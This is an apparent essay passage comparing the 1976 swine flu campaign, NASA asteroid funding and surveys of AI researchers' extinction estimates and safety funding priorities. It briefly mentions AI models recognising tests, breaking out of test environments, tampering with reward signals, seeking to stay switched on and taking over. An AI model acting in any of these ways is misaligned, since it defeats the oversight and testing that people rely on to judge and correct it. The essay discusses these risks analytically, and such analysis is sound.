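In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal, soon after vaccination. More reports followed, and a survey of neurologists in 11 states suggested that vaccination raised the risk. On 16 December Ford agreed to suspend the programme. CDC's early analysis put the risk of the syndrome at about 1 in 105,000 vaccinations, and the risk of dying from it at 1 in 2 million. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza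 Immunization Program* (1979) reported 1,098 cases nationwide over four months, 532 of them in people who had recently been vaccinated. Some of those people would have developed the syndrome anyway. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites an estimate of about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, which implies at least 400 extra cases in all.

Vaccinating may still have been the right decision despite this side effect. Suppose that in March the chance of a pandemic like the one in 1918 was 1 in 2,500, and that it would have killed the million people Mathews predicted. The expected loss was then 400 lives. Vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have caused about 107 deaths from the syndrome, so a fully effective vaccine would still have saved lives on average. But if the chance fell below about 1 in 9,000, vaccinating everyone would, on average,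 have killed more people than it saved. After ten months without a second outbreak, officials had good reason to think the chance had fallen substantially.

Sencer, who had lost his job in February 1977, and Donald Millar, who ran the programme at CDC, still defended it 30 years later. They argued that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little, and that $137 million was a small sum beside the cost of a pandemic. This is a good defence of making the vaccine, but a weaker one of injecting it before the virus had spread, a decision they themselves called "worthy of serious question and debate". They also conceded that Ford's sponsorship had made the programme harder to change or stop.

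### Counting asteroids

Officials preparing for an asteroid impact can base their estimate of the risk on a count of asteroids. Astronomers survey part of the sky, estimate how many asteroids of each size cross the Earth's path, and calculate how often one should hit. By the usual estimates, an asteroid 140 metres across, big enough to devastate a region, strikes about once every 20,000 years. An asteroid a kilometre across, which could cause a global disaster, strikes once every several hundred thousand years.

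Searching for asteroids also changes the estimate. A rate of one impact in 20,000 years gives a 0.5 per cent chance of an impact in the next century. But astronomers can calculate the orbit of each object they find, and no known asteroid of 140 metres or more has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in that time. Once they have found 45 per cent of these objects, the remaining risk comes from the other 55 per cent, and the chance falls to about 0.28 per cent. If they found 90 per cent, it would fall to 0.05 per cent. The survey cannot deflect an asteroid, but it would give governments years to act if it found one on course for the Earth.

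Congress took up the search for asteroids after fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter in July 1994, and the House science committee pressed for a survey. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across within ten years. NASA met the goal while spending only $3 million to $5 million a year, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*.

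In 2004 astronomers discovered Apophis, an asteroid that at first seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. The next year Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. This time NASA fell far short, finding 24 per cent by September 2014 and about 45 per cent by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). An asteroid 50 to 200 metres across passed closer to the Earth than the Moon in June 2020, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. The astronomer Amy Mainzer told a House committee that NASA had lacked sensitive enough telescopes, according to the Space Foundation. This was largely because Congress had set the goal without providing money to meet it.

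### What raised NASA's budget

Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, traced the budget year by year in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019). The table shows the main increases Dreier identified.

| Fiscal year | Budget for planetary defence | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | the 2005 goal, with no money attached |
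| 2012 | $20.4 million | a plan to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | a plan to move a small asteroid near the Moon for astronauts to explore |
| 2019 | about $150 million | DART, a spacecraft designed to knock an asteroid off course |

None of these increases followed a higher estimate of the risk, and a visible event probably didn't cause them either. In February 2013 an 18-metre object exploded above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people, but by then the White House had settled its request to double the budget for 2014. Dreier thinks the money came when the search served something else that NASA or Congress wanted. For instance, astronauts needed an asteroid to visit, and the Maryland laboratory that built DART had no other planetary mission coming up. In slides for a later Planetary Society talk, *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than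 4000% in 15 Years*, Dreier wrote that external events drive policy and internal events drive funding.

His evidence is the timing of the increases and the reasons NASA gave in its budget requests. Agencies choose reasons they expect to persuade, so the requests do not prove that NASA would have asked for less without the astronauts. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had also explained in a 2010 report how larger budgets would improve detection. That could have led officials to expect more from the money without changing their view of the danger.

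Later cuts support Dreier's explanation, because the danger from asteroids had not changed. NASA plans to finish the survey with NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that can detect dark asteroids by their heat. The project needed $174 million in 2023 and received $90 million. In a 2023 paper, Dreier attributed the cuts to NASA's renewed interest in the Moon, which meant that planetary defence no longer served the agency's other goals. The delay moved the launch deadline from 2026 to 2028, and the estimated cost rose from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

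Support for the telescope has since recovered. Congress gave it $300 million for 2026, more than the White House had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. But the office in charge of planetary defence had only one full-time civil servant in May 2025.

### A rule fixed in advance

Since 2017 NASA has had the kind of rule that Alexander asked for. The agency must notify the White House, Congress and other departments if an object more than 10 metres across has at least a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. In January 2025 an asteroid called 2024 YR4 was given more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. NASA sent the required notices and also informed the United Nations. The estimate rose to about 3 per cent in February, but before the end of the month new observations had made it negligible.

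When an asteroid is going to miss the Earth, the estimated chance of a hit normally rises and then suddenly falls. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross the Earth's orbit somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 1.3 per cent. Better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2 per cent, although the asteroid has not changed course. If a further observation shortens the line so that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero.

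The false alarm did little harm because the rule called for a warning and more observation, which officials could drop as soon as the estimate fell. In 1976, by contrast, Ford had announced a vaccination campaign and could not reverse that decision without publicly admitting an error.

### How officials weigh small chances

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is when the outcome arouses strong feelings. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1 per cent and only $10 when it was 99 per cent. For a $20 fine, which arouses less feeling, the median answers were $1 and $18.

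Memories of 1918 had a similar effect in 1976. Cooper's father, a doctor, had told him ghastly stories about that pandemic, and Mathews sent colleagues copies of a new history of it. But Mathews also had a political reason to act on any probability above zero, since voters would blame him more for deaths than for wasted vaccine. An official who felt no dread might have made the same choice. Feeling doesn't explain the asteroid budgets either. Six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2023 that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, but that year the telescope received about half the money it needed.

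In November 2001, according to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice-President Dick Cheney argued that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind called this the "one per cent doctrine". It fails when the response is also dangerous. In 1976 an official following it would have had to vaccinate everyone because of a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic, and to vaccinate nobody if there was a 1 per cent chance that the vaccine would prove disastrous. NASA also acts on a 1 per cent chance of an asteroid impact, but it keeps its response in proportion to that probability.

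Officials also respond too weakly to differences in how much good a programme does. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US government officials to value programmes with different effects. According to their preregistered plan (Bell and Toma, 2021), the programmes differed in how many people they helped, what kind of benefit they brought and how long it lasted. The officials' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33, which implies that doubling a programme's impact would raise its value to them by about 26 per cent, when it should raise it by 100. Members of the public did worse, with an elasticity of 0.21.

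Toma and Bell then tried two aids, one that showed programmes side by side and another that combined their effects into a single measure of impact. Together, the aids raised the officials' elasticity by an average of 0.20, enough for a doubling of impact to add about 44 per cent. According to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, officials who had worked with evaluations before were no more sensitive than the rest.

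These experiments concerned ordinary programmes with known effects, so they may understate the difficulty of judging a remote disaster. They suggest that part of the problem is arithmetic, which better presentation can ease. Officials will also use evidence when they get it. In one experiment in *How Research Affects Policy*, telling Brazilian mayors about research on tax reminder letters made their cities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

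### Which case is closer to AI

Estimates of AI risk resemble the 1976 flu estimates much more than the asteroid estimates. The flu experts had three well-recorded pandemics to reason from, and their private figures still differed by a factor of ten. AI researchers have no past cases, and their estimates differ even more. They also have nothing like an orbit calculation, which brings people with different opinions towards the same answer as data come in. As in 1976, there is time pressure, but it comes from rival developers rather than from the supply of eggs needed for vaccine.

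Testing AI models is a little like searching for asteroids, because a developer can repeat the same test on each new model. But when a survey of the sky finds nothing, the estimated risk falls by a known amount. Experts disagree about how much a clean test result should lower the estimated risk from an AI model that may have recognised the test.

AI differs from both cases in what is hard to undo. In 1976 it was the precaution, because nobody could reverse an injection. With AI it is more often the decision to go ahead, because a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot recall the copies. Alignment research is more like making the vaccine, which costs money but commits nobody to using it. Alexander's reasoning therefore favours paying for research and testing even at a fairly low p(doom), and waiting for evidence before taking any step that nobody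 can reverse. A pause is only partly reversible, since a government can lift it but may not be able to recover a lead lost in the meantime.

NASA's rule works because astronomers agree on how to calculate the 1 per cent, but AI researchers have no agreed way to calculate p(doom). Neustadt and Fineberg's proposed trigger for swine flu, a second outbreak of a stated size, required no agreement on a probability. An AI company could likewise announce that it will stop training a model if the model breaks out of its test environment, and outsiders could check whether the company kept its word.

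## What AI researchers believe about the risk and what they want funded

Nobody can calculate p(doom) in a way that other experts accept, so expert estimates are opinions. Several groups have surveyed AI researchers and other specialists, and some also asked what work deserves more support. Most AI researchers who answered want more safety research. But in February 2026, a group of specialists ranked technical safety research tenth of 14 fields that might get more money and staff, even though their typical estimate of p(doom) was five times that of AI researchers in general.

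### Five per cent, or ten

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the most widely quoted figures on what AI researchers believe about the risk. In October 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues emailed researchers who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, offering each $50 to take part. They received answers from 2,778 people, 15 per cent of those they reached. The invitation described the subject vaguely so that people's views on risk would not affect whether they answered.

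Grace and her colleagues asked everyone a general question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. They also asked each person one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random, to test the effect of wording.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
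| AI advances cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. People were randomly assigned to the questions, so the wording probably explains the difference. Naming a specific cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

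The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. A campaigner who quotes the mean of 16 per cent and a sceptic who quotes the median of 5 per cent may therefore be using the same answers.

Seventy per cent of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it does, up from 49 per cent in 2016. Support grew even though the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Expecting powerful AI sooner does not explain the change either. Support had already reached 68 per cent by 2022, when researchers' median date for machines that could do every task had moved only from 2061 to 2060. Over the same period, researchers came to see alignment as more important, more urgent and harder. The 49 per cent figure comes from only 167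 people, so the size of the increase in support is uncertain.

Grace and her colleagues defined safety research broadly, as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, including policy research. Support for alignment research was weaker. The survey summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would deliver what people ask for and not what they want. Fifty-four per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. They also disagreed about pace. Thirty-five per cent would have felt most optimistic with slower progress over the next five years, and 38 per cent with faster progress.

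AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, conducted a later round in 2024. Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, in a reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* AI Impacts still had not listed them on its blog as of January 2026.

### Asking for the greatest worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London criticised the 2023 survey for asking researchers to estimate the probability of extinction. They objected that this treats researchers as forecasters and gives them no room to describe the risks in their own way. In the summer of 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take part in their own unpaid survey. The response rate was 7.6 per cent, and they analysed 4,260 replies.

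One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 topics. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk.

That figure depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. Alignment and control had its own category, which accounted for another 4 per cent. Advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment accounted for between 1 and 2 per cent each. Even a generous count that adds all of these to existential risk comes to at most 12 per cent of researchers, slightly more than the share who worried most about malicious use.

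The results of the two surveys are compatible because respondents gave a probability in one and a ranking in the other. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already doing harm. Researchers could all think extinction likely and still never name it as their greatest worry, if each ranked it second.

The surveys suggest that few researchers rank their worries by expected value, since if they did, even a small chance of extinction would outweigh most other harms. Alternatively, many may answer 5 per cent when asked for a probability but not believe it firmly enough for it to affect their priorities. A ranking is closer to a funding decision than a probability estimate is, because a budget also forces a choice between problems. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked how governments should change their funding of AI, researchers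 clearly favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military uses.

### A lower bar for catastrophe

The definition of the harm matters as much as the type of question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 participants came from universities, companies, governments and campaign groups, and some had nominated themselves. Of the 826 people the team invited from its own list or on a colleague's recommendation, 20 per cent took part.

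Between September and November 2025, the experts judged 24 types of risk from AI. A "catastrophic" outcome meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion (which a single severe hurricane can cause), or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. For 18 of the risks, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was at least 10 per cent if governments and companies took no new measures. Given that definition, the result is less alarming than it sounds next to the 2023 survey. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasters who used a threshold of 800 million deaths gave probabilities of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030.

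The experts also estimated how much precautions would help, which few surveys ask. They expected "pragmatic" measures to lower the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI from about 17 to 9 per cent. The study did not define these measures, so we cannot tell from it what that reduction would cost. One expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a strict licensing law. Each expert rated only the risks they knew well, and people tend to specialise in risks that worry them.

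### Familiarity and concern

Field tested whether people who know the ideas behind AI safety are more concerned about the risk. One such idea is scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew this term were also less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks.

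Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim of overstatement was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that answer. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety. Field tried to change opinions by giving each participant one of four short texts, three of them about the dangers of new technology, and found no clear effect.

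A longer event had more influence. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people before and after the talk and discussion. The median estimate of existential risk rose from the 40–60 to the 60–80 per cent band. Nine of the 15 people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

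An hour of argument can therefore move newcomers, though nobody measured whether the change lasted. Selection also matters a lot. On a question Kestin and Soares had adapted from the 2023 survey, the audience's median was about ten times that of AI researchers even before the talk. People who attend a talk arguing that everyone will die are likely to be worried already. Kestin and Soares had also told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which may have raised the estimates further.

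### High estimates and a preference for other work

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers asked participants how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was and where they wanted resources to go. The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

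Respondents' median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The question covered every cause, not only AI, and respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One put the probability of extinction itself below 10 per cent and thought that a future without human control might still have value.

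The organisers then asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to each of several problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by a group of people using AI scored +0.78. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, a slight preference for fewer resources. Respondents could also choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, and only 15 per cent chose technical AI safety research. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States.

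These answers can be reconciled with a median of 25 per cent, even though in Jones's model a 5 per cent risk would justify spending a third of GDP on reducing it. Jones's budgets are totals, while the organisers asked about changes from present spending. Most of the respondents already worked on these problems, so they had little reason to doubt that the problems deserved money, but they may have thought that the next dollar or recruit would do more good elsewhere.

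Several respondents said they had favoured neglected problems. This can make sense even for someone who thinks misaligned AI is the greater danger. Suppose misaligned AI has a 20 per cent chance of taking over, and another $10 million would cut that by 0.01 percentage points because many researchers already work on the problem. Suppose also that people using AI have a 5 per cent chance of taking over, and the same sum would cut that by 0.03 points because hardly anyone has tried to prevent it. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the money does three times as much good when spent on the smaller risk.

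A shortage of talent may also help explain the result. Philanthropic funding for AI safety had grown, and in memos written for the meeting, participants broadly agreed that the field lacked skilled people more than money. If so, more money would do little for technical research until more people could do it. This is only a partial explanation, because "resources" includes people, and respondents could have asked for more people to work on misalignment.

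Expectations about timing divided the group more clearly. Respondents who expected AI to be able to automate more than 90 per cent of 2025 jobs by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI. Those who expected this later leaned substantially towards fewer, and their answers account for nearly all of the negative average. People who expect powerful AI soon may see little time left to make it safe, while people who expect it in 2040 may think that later researchers will have better systems to study. Respondents with shorter timelines also tended to give somewhat higher estimates of the risk, which may have influenced what they wanted funded. The organisers did not break down the allocations by estimate of risk, so the results cannot separate the effect of timelines from the effect of beliefs about the danger.

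The question was also ambiguous. A researcher who commented on the results pointed out that some people may have imagined a growing budget and voted for more of everything, while others may have imagined a fixed budget, where any increase has to come from something else. For the second group, a negative score for misaligned AI meant only that they thought the money should go to other problems first. The average was so close to zero that a few people reading the question differently could have changed its sign.

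People who choose policy over technical research may still be concerned about misalignment, because a law that slowed development would reduce that danger too. One respondent wanted much more effort to go into a slowdown or moratorium. Some people also doubt that research alone can solve the problem. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, an older survey of MIRI's research team and other safety specialists, notes that some respondents might expect significant risk from misalignment even after a huge research effort. For them, a high p(doom) partly reflects a belief that research has a limited effect.

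The same commentator criticised the sample, arguing that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas. The organisers had then, he said, given them a reading list in which prominent members of the group called for more work on the risk of people using AI to take over. He thought that calling the result a consensus of leaders amplified opinions that he guessed made up about 30 per cent of thinking in the field. Another critic listed five groups outside this circle, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic AI researchers. A participant replied that about half of these groups were reasonably well represented.

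One of the organisers accepted that reading the memos may have had some effect but thought it small. Many participants had probably answered before they read them, and the organisers had soon begun to rank the memos by participants' votes. The criticism weakens any claim that the whole field wants resources moved towards the danger of a takeover by humans. It matters less for the narrower finding that people can put the risk at 25 per cent and still not want technical research to come first, because even an unrepresentative group can show that some people hold both views.

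### Forecasters who stayed apart

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars, argued for months and ended far apart. If they disagreed because they had heard different arguments, this long exchange should have brought them closer. Grace and colleagues report that the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, while the AI experts' median was 3 per cent.

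Individual estimates differed far more. Among people who gave an estimate above zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37 per cent.

The medians of different groups suggest how much depends on who answers.

| Group | Reason for being in the sample | Median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | forecasting record | 0.38% | extinction from AI by 2100 |
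| AI experts, 2022 | knowledge of AI | 3% | extinction from AI by 2100 |
| Existential-risk experts, 2022 | knowledge of existential risk | 4.75% | extinction from AI by 2100 |
| AI authors, 2023 | recent publications | 5% | extinction or similar from AI within 100 years |
| Summit participants, 2026 | leading role in existential-risk work | 25% | extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 |
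| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | interest in the event | about 50% | extinction or similar from AI if companies proceed unimpeded |

Groups whose members are more likely to have joined because they were worried tend to give higher estimates of the risk. Differences in wording and date explain some of the gap, and people who study a danger closely may also be right about it. Forecasts on nearer-term questions offer mixed evidence on this. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of a self-selected group gave more than a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate, so worry did not stop its members from judging progress well. Other forecasters have underestimated AI. Kestin and Soares point out that AI systems reached the standard needed to win the International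 Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters in 2021 had expected. But skill at predicting what AI can do may not carry over to predicting whether people will lose control of it.

Forecasters can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters predicted when governments would restrict powerful models. Some saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived and restrictions would soon follow. Others thought voluntary restraint would replace government action. If people interpret evidence through such different assumptions, their estimates may not converge for years, even with more evidence.

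### Whether the numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They argue that forecasters have only personal judgement to rely on, because there are no past cases or well-tested theory to calculate from. Narayanan and Kapoor think expressing this judgement as a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement.

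A good forecasting record is weak evidence that someone can estimate the chance of rare events accurately. Forecasters often receive a penalty equal to the square of their error. Someone who gives a 1 per cent chance to an event that does not happen receives a penalty of 0.0001, and someone who gives 0.01 per cent receives 0.00000001. Both scores are almost perfect, although one estimate is a hundred times the other. Finding out which forecaster was right would require observing a very large number of similar events, which is impossible for human extinction.

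Wording effects support Narayanan and Kapoor. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their median answer was 5% when they were asked for a percentage. When they were asked for odds and shown examples of other unlikely events, their answer was about 750,000 times lower, or roughly 1 in 15 million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but nobody has tested them on these two versions.

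Grace and her colleagues agree that AI researchers are not reliable forecasters, but argue that everyone has to depend on educated guesses about the future of AI and that people who know the technology are well placed to make them. They would use the estimates alongside other evidence, such as trends in computing and economic analysis. They also point out that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. This works when errors are independent and cancel out, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, but not when a question's wording pushes everyone in the same direction.

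An official who refuses to use a probability still has to set a budget. Spending nothing on AI safety makes sense only if the risk is very small or the work does no good, so an official who spends nothing has judged one or the other to be true without saying so. In 1976, the decision still depended on the odds of a pandemic even though the memos left them out, and the omission made the decision harder to question.

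Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this is a reason to prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Testing models before release could be worth its cost whether the risk is 0.4 per cent or 25 per cent. A ban on more capable models is harder to justify to people who reject the high estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a democratic government needs reasons those people could accept before it restricts their freedom. Their argument is therefore strongest against severe restrictions and much weaker against research. Its weakness is that modest measures everyone can accept may be far too little if the high estimates are right.

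The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) took another approach, asking people whether the risk exceeded their own limit. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence. The 111 respondents were current and former officials, military officers and technical experts. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 per cent thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed their limit for continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

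Respondents could answer this question without agreeing on how large the risk was or how much risk was acceptable. One may have thought the risk was 2 per cent and accepted no more than 1 per cent, while another may have thought it was 20 per cent and accepted no more than 10 per cent. Their answers still depend on a guess about the risk, and thinking it exceeds their limit does not commit them to act. One respondent expected safety to keep taking "a back seat" to rapid development.

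## Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, 2015–2026

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, has been making grants based on its own beliefs for over ten years and has published many of its reasons. Its record shows actual spending, whereas surveys show what people would like others to fund. It began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, later became Open Philanthropy, and took its present name in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. It also pays for malaria vaccine trials and campaigns for farm animals, so its staff have to weigh spending on AI against spending on causes whose results they can measure.

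### A 10 per cent chance within 20 years

In the 2015 overview *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Coefficient Giving's staff argued that the danger was plausible and the stakes so large that extreme uncertainty was a reason to prepare. They gave no probability of catastrophe. Few people were preparing. MIRI had raised $1.2 million in 2014, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million a year. When Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants, about 300 groups applied for a total of nearly $100 million.

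Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, made AI a priority for Open Philanthropy the next year. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. By this he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 per cent.

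This was the probability that the technology would arrive, not p(doom). Karnofsky expected the effects of AI to be good on the whole. In a second essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that a catastrophic accident probably did not have "a high overall likelihood", because he expected people to take precautions.

Karnofsky judged every cause by its importance (how many people it affects and how deeply), its neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and its tractability (whether useful work is possible). He had long thought that AI risk was important and neglected. His main doubt was about tractability, since work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be futile. He changed his mind because a one in ten chance of transformative AI within 20 years made early work more likely to matter, and because conversations with researchers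 had convinced him that they could already study some of the problems. For example, a system that learns by seeking a reward might tamper with the signal that delivers the reward, and researchers could try to design one that would not.

He therefore believed the stakes were high well before the programme began, and the programme followed when he became more hopeful about what money could do. He also said that without the 10 per cent estimate about timing, he would probably still have funded work on AI risk, but would have given it a lower priority.

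A hypothetical example shows how such a low estimate can support a large programme. Suppose transformative AI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years and, if it arrived, a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The combined risk would be 0.5 per cent, or 37 million expected deaths based on the world's 2016 population. A $100 million programme that removed a thousandth of that risk would save 37,000 lives on average, at about $2,700 each. If it removed only a hundred-thousandth, each life would cost about $270,000. A US government agency would still consider that good value, but a funder that can also pay for malaria prevention might not.

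Nobody could measure which of these fractions was more accurate. Karnofsky accepted this uncertainty because Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, in which a funder expects many grants to fail and hopes a few will succeed enough to justify the rest.

### Doubts stated at the time

Karnofsky listed his reservations in the same essay: preventing accidents might be easy, AI companies might do the necessary work without help, and publicity might lead governments to regulate too early. He also feared that he was listening to an echo chamber. His closest technical advisers were friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. One of them was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

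To test their views, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked to speak with 35 AI researchers and had spoken with 25 by the time he wrote. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected and became slightly more confident. But a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be sceptical declined to talk, so the small number of sceptics was weaker evidence than it looked.

Open Philanthropy's first large commitment was its senior employees' time. Karnofsky saw few grants that staff could investigate quickly and was unsure whether he would find any very large ones that year. He promised to reconsider the commitment after about a year.

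### From five fellows to a billion dollars

One early grant helped set up a research centre based on Stuart Russell's interests, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a students' side project, a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first group had five fellows. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the programme, known as MATS, now trains several groups a year, each of about 100 people. MATS reports that more than 80 per cent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security.

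Spending grew much faster after 2024. The table combines Berger's figures for technical safety research with the wider totals in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which also include computer security and "fieldbuilding", such as training people and starting organisations.

| Year | Technical safety research | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
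|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | no figure published | over $1 billion expected |

In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three years.

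These are commitments, and grantees will spend some of the money in later years. Berger said that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, but the AI commitments, a $1 billion allocation to global health charities and more than $150 million for protection against pandemics already add up to more than that. Coefficient may be counting commitments in one figure and payments in another.

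### Why the budget grew

Coefficient's two main stated reasons for urgency in 2026 are that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that a wave of new donors may follow. It wants organisations to grow before the new money arrives, because hiring and planning take time. It also says it is finding more projects it wants to fund. It does not mention a higher probability that AI, once built, will cause a catastrophe.

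Shorter timelines can raise the expected harm even if views of how dangerous AI is stay the same. In the example above, if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the risk over that period rises from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent. Shorter timelines also leave less time to prepare. Berger, who had spent years on global health, at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In March 2026 he wrote that people who expected powerful AI soon had predicted progress much better than he had.

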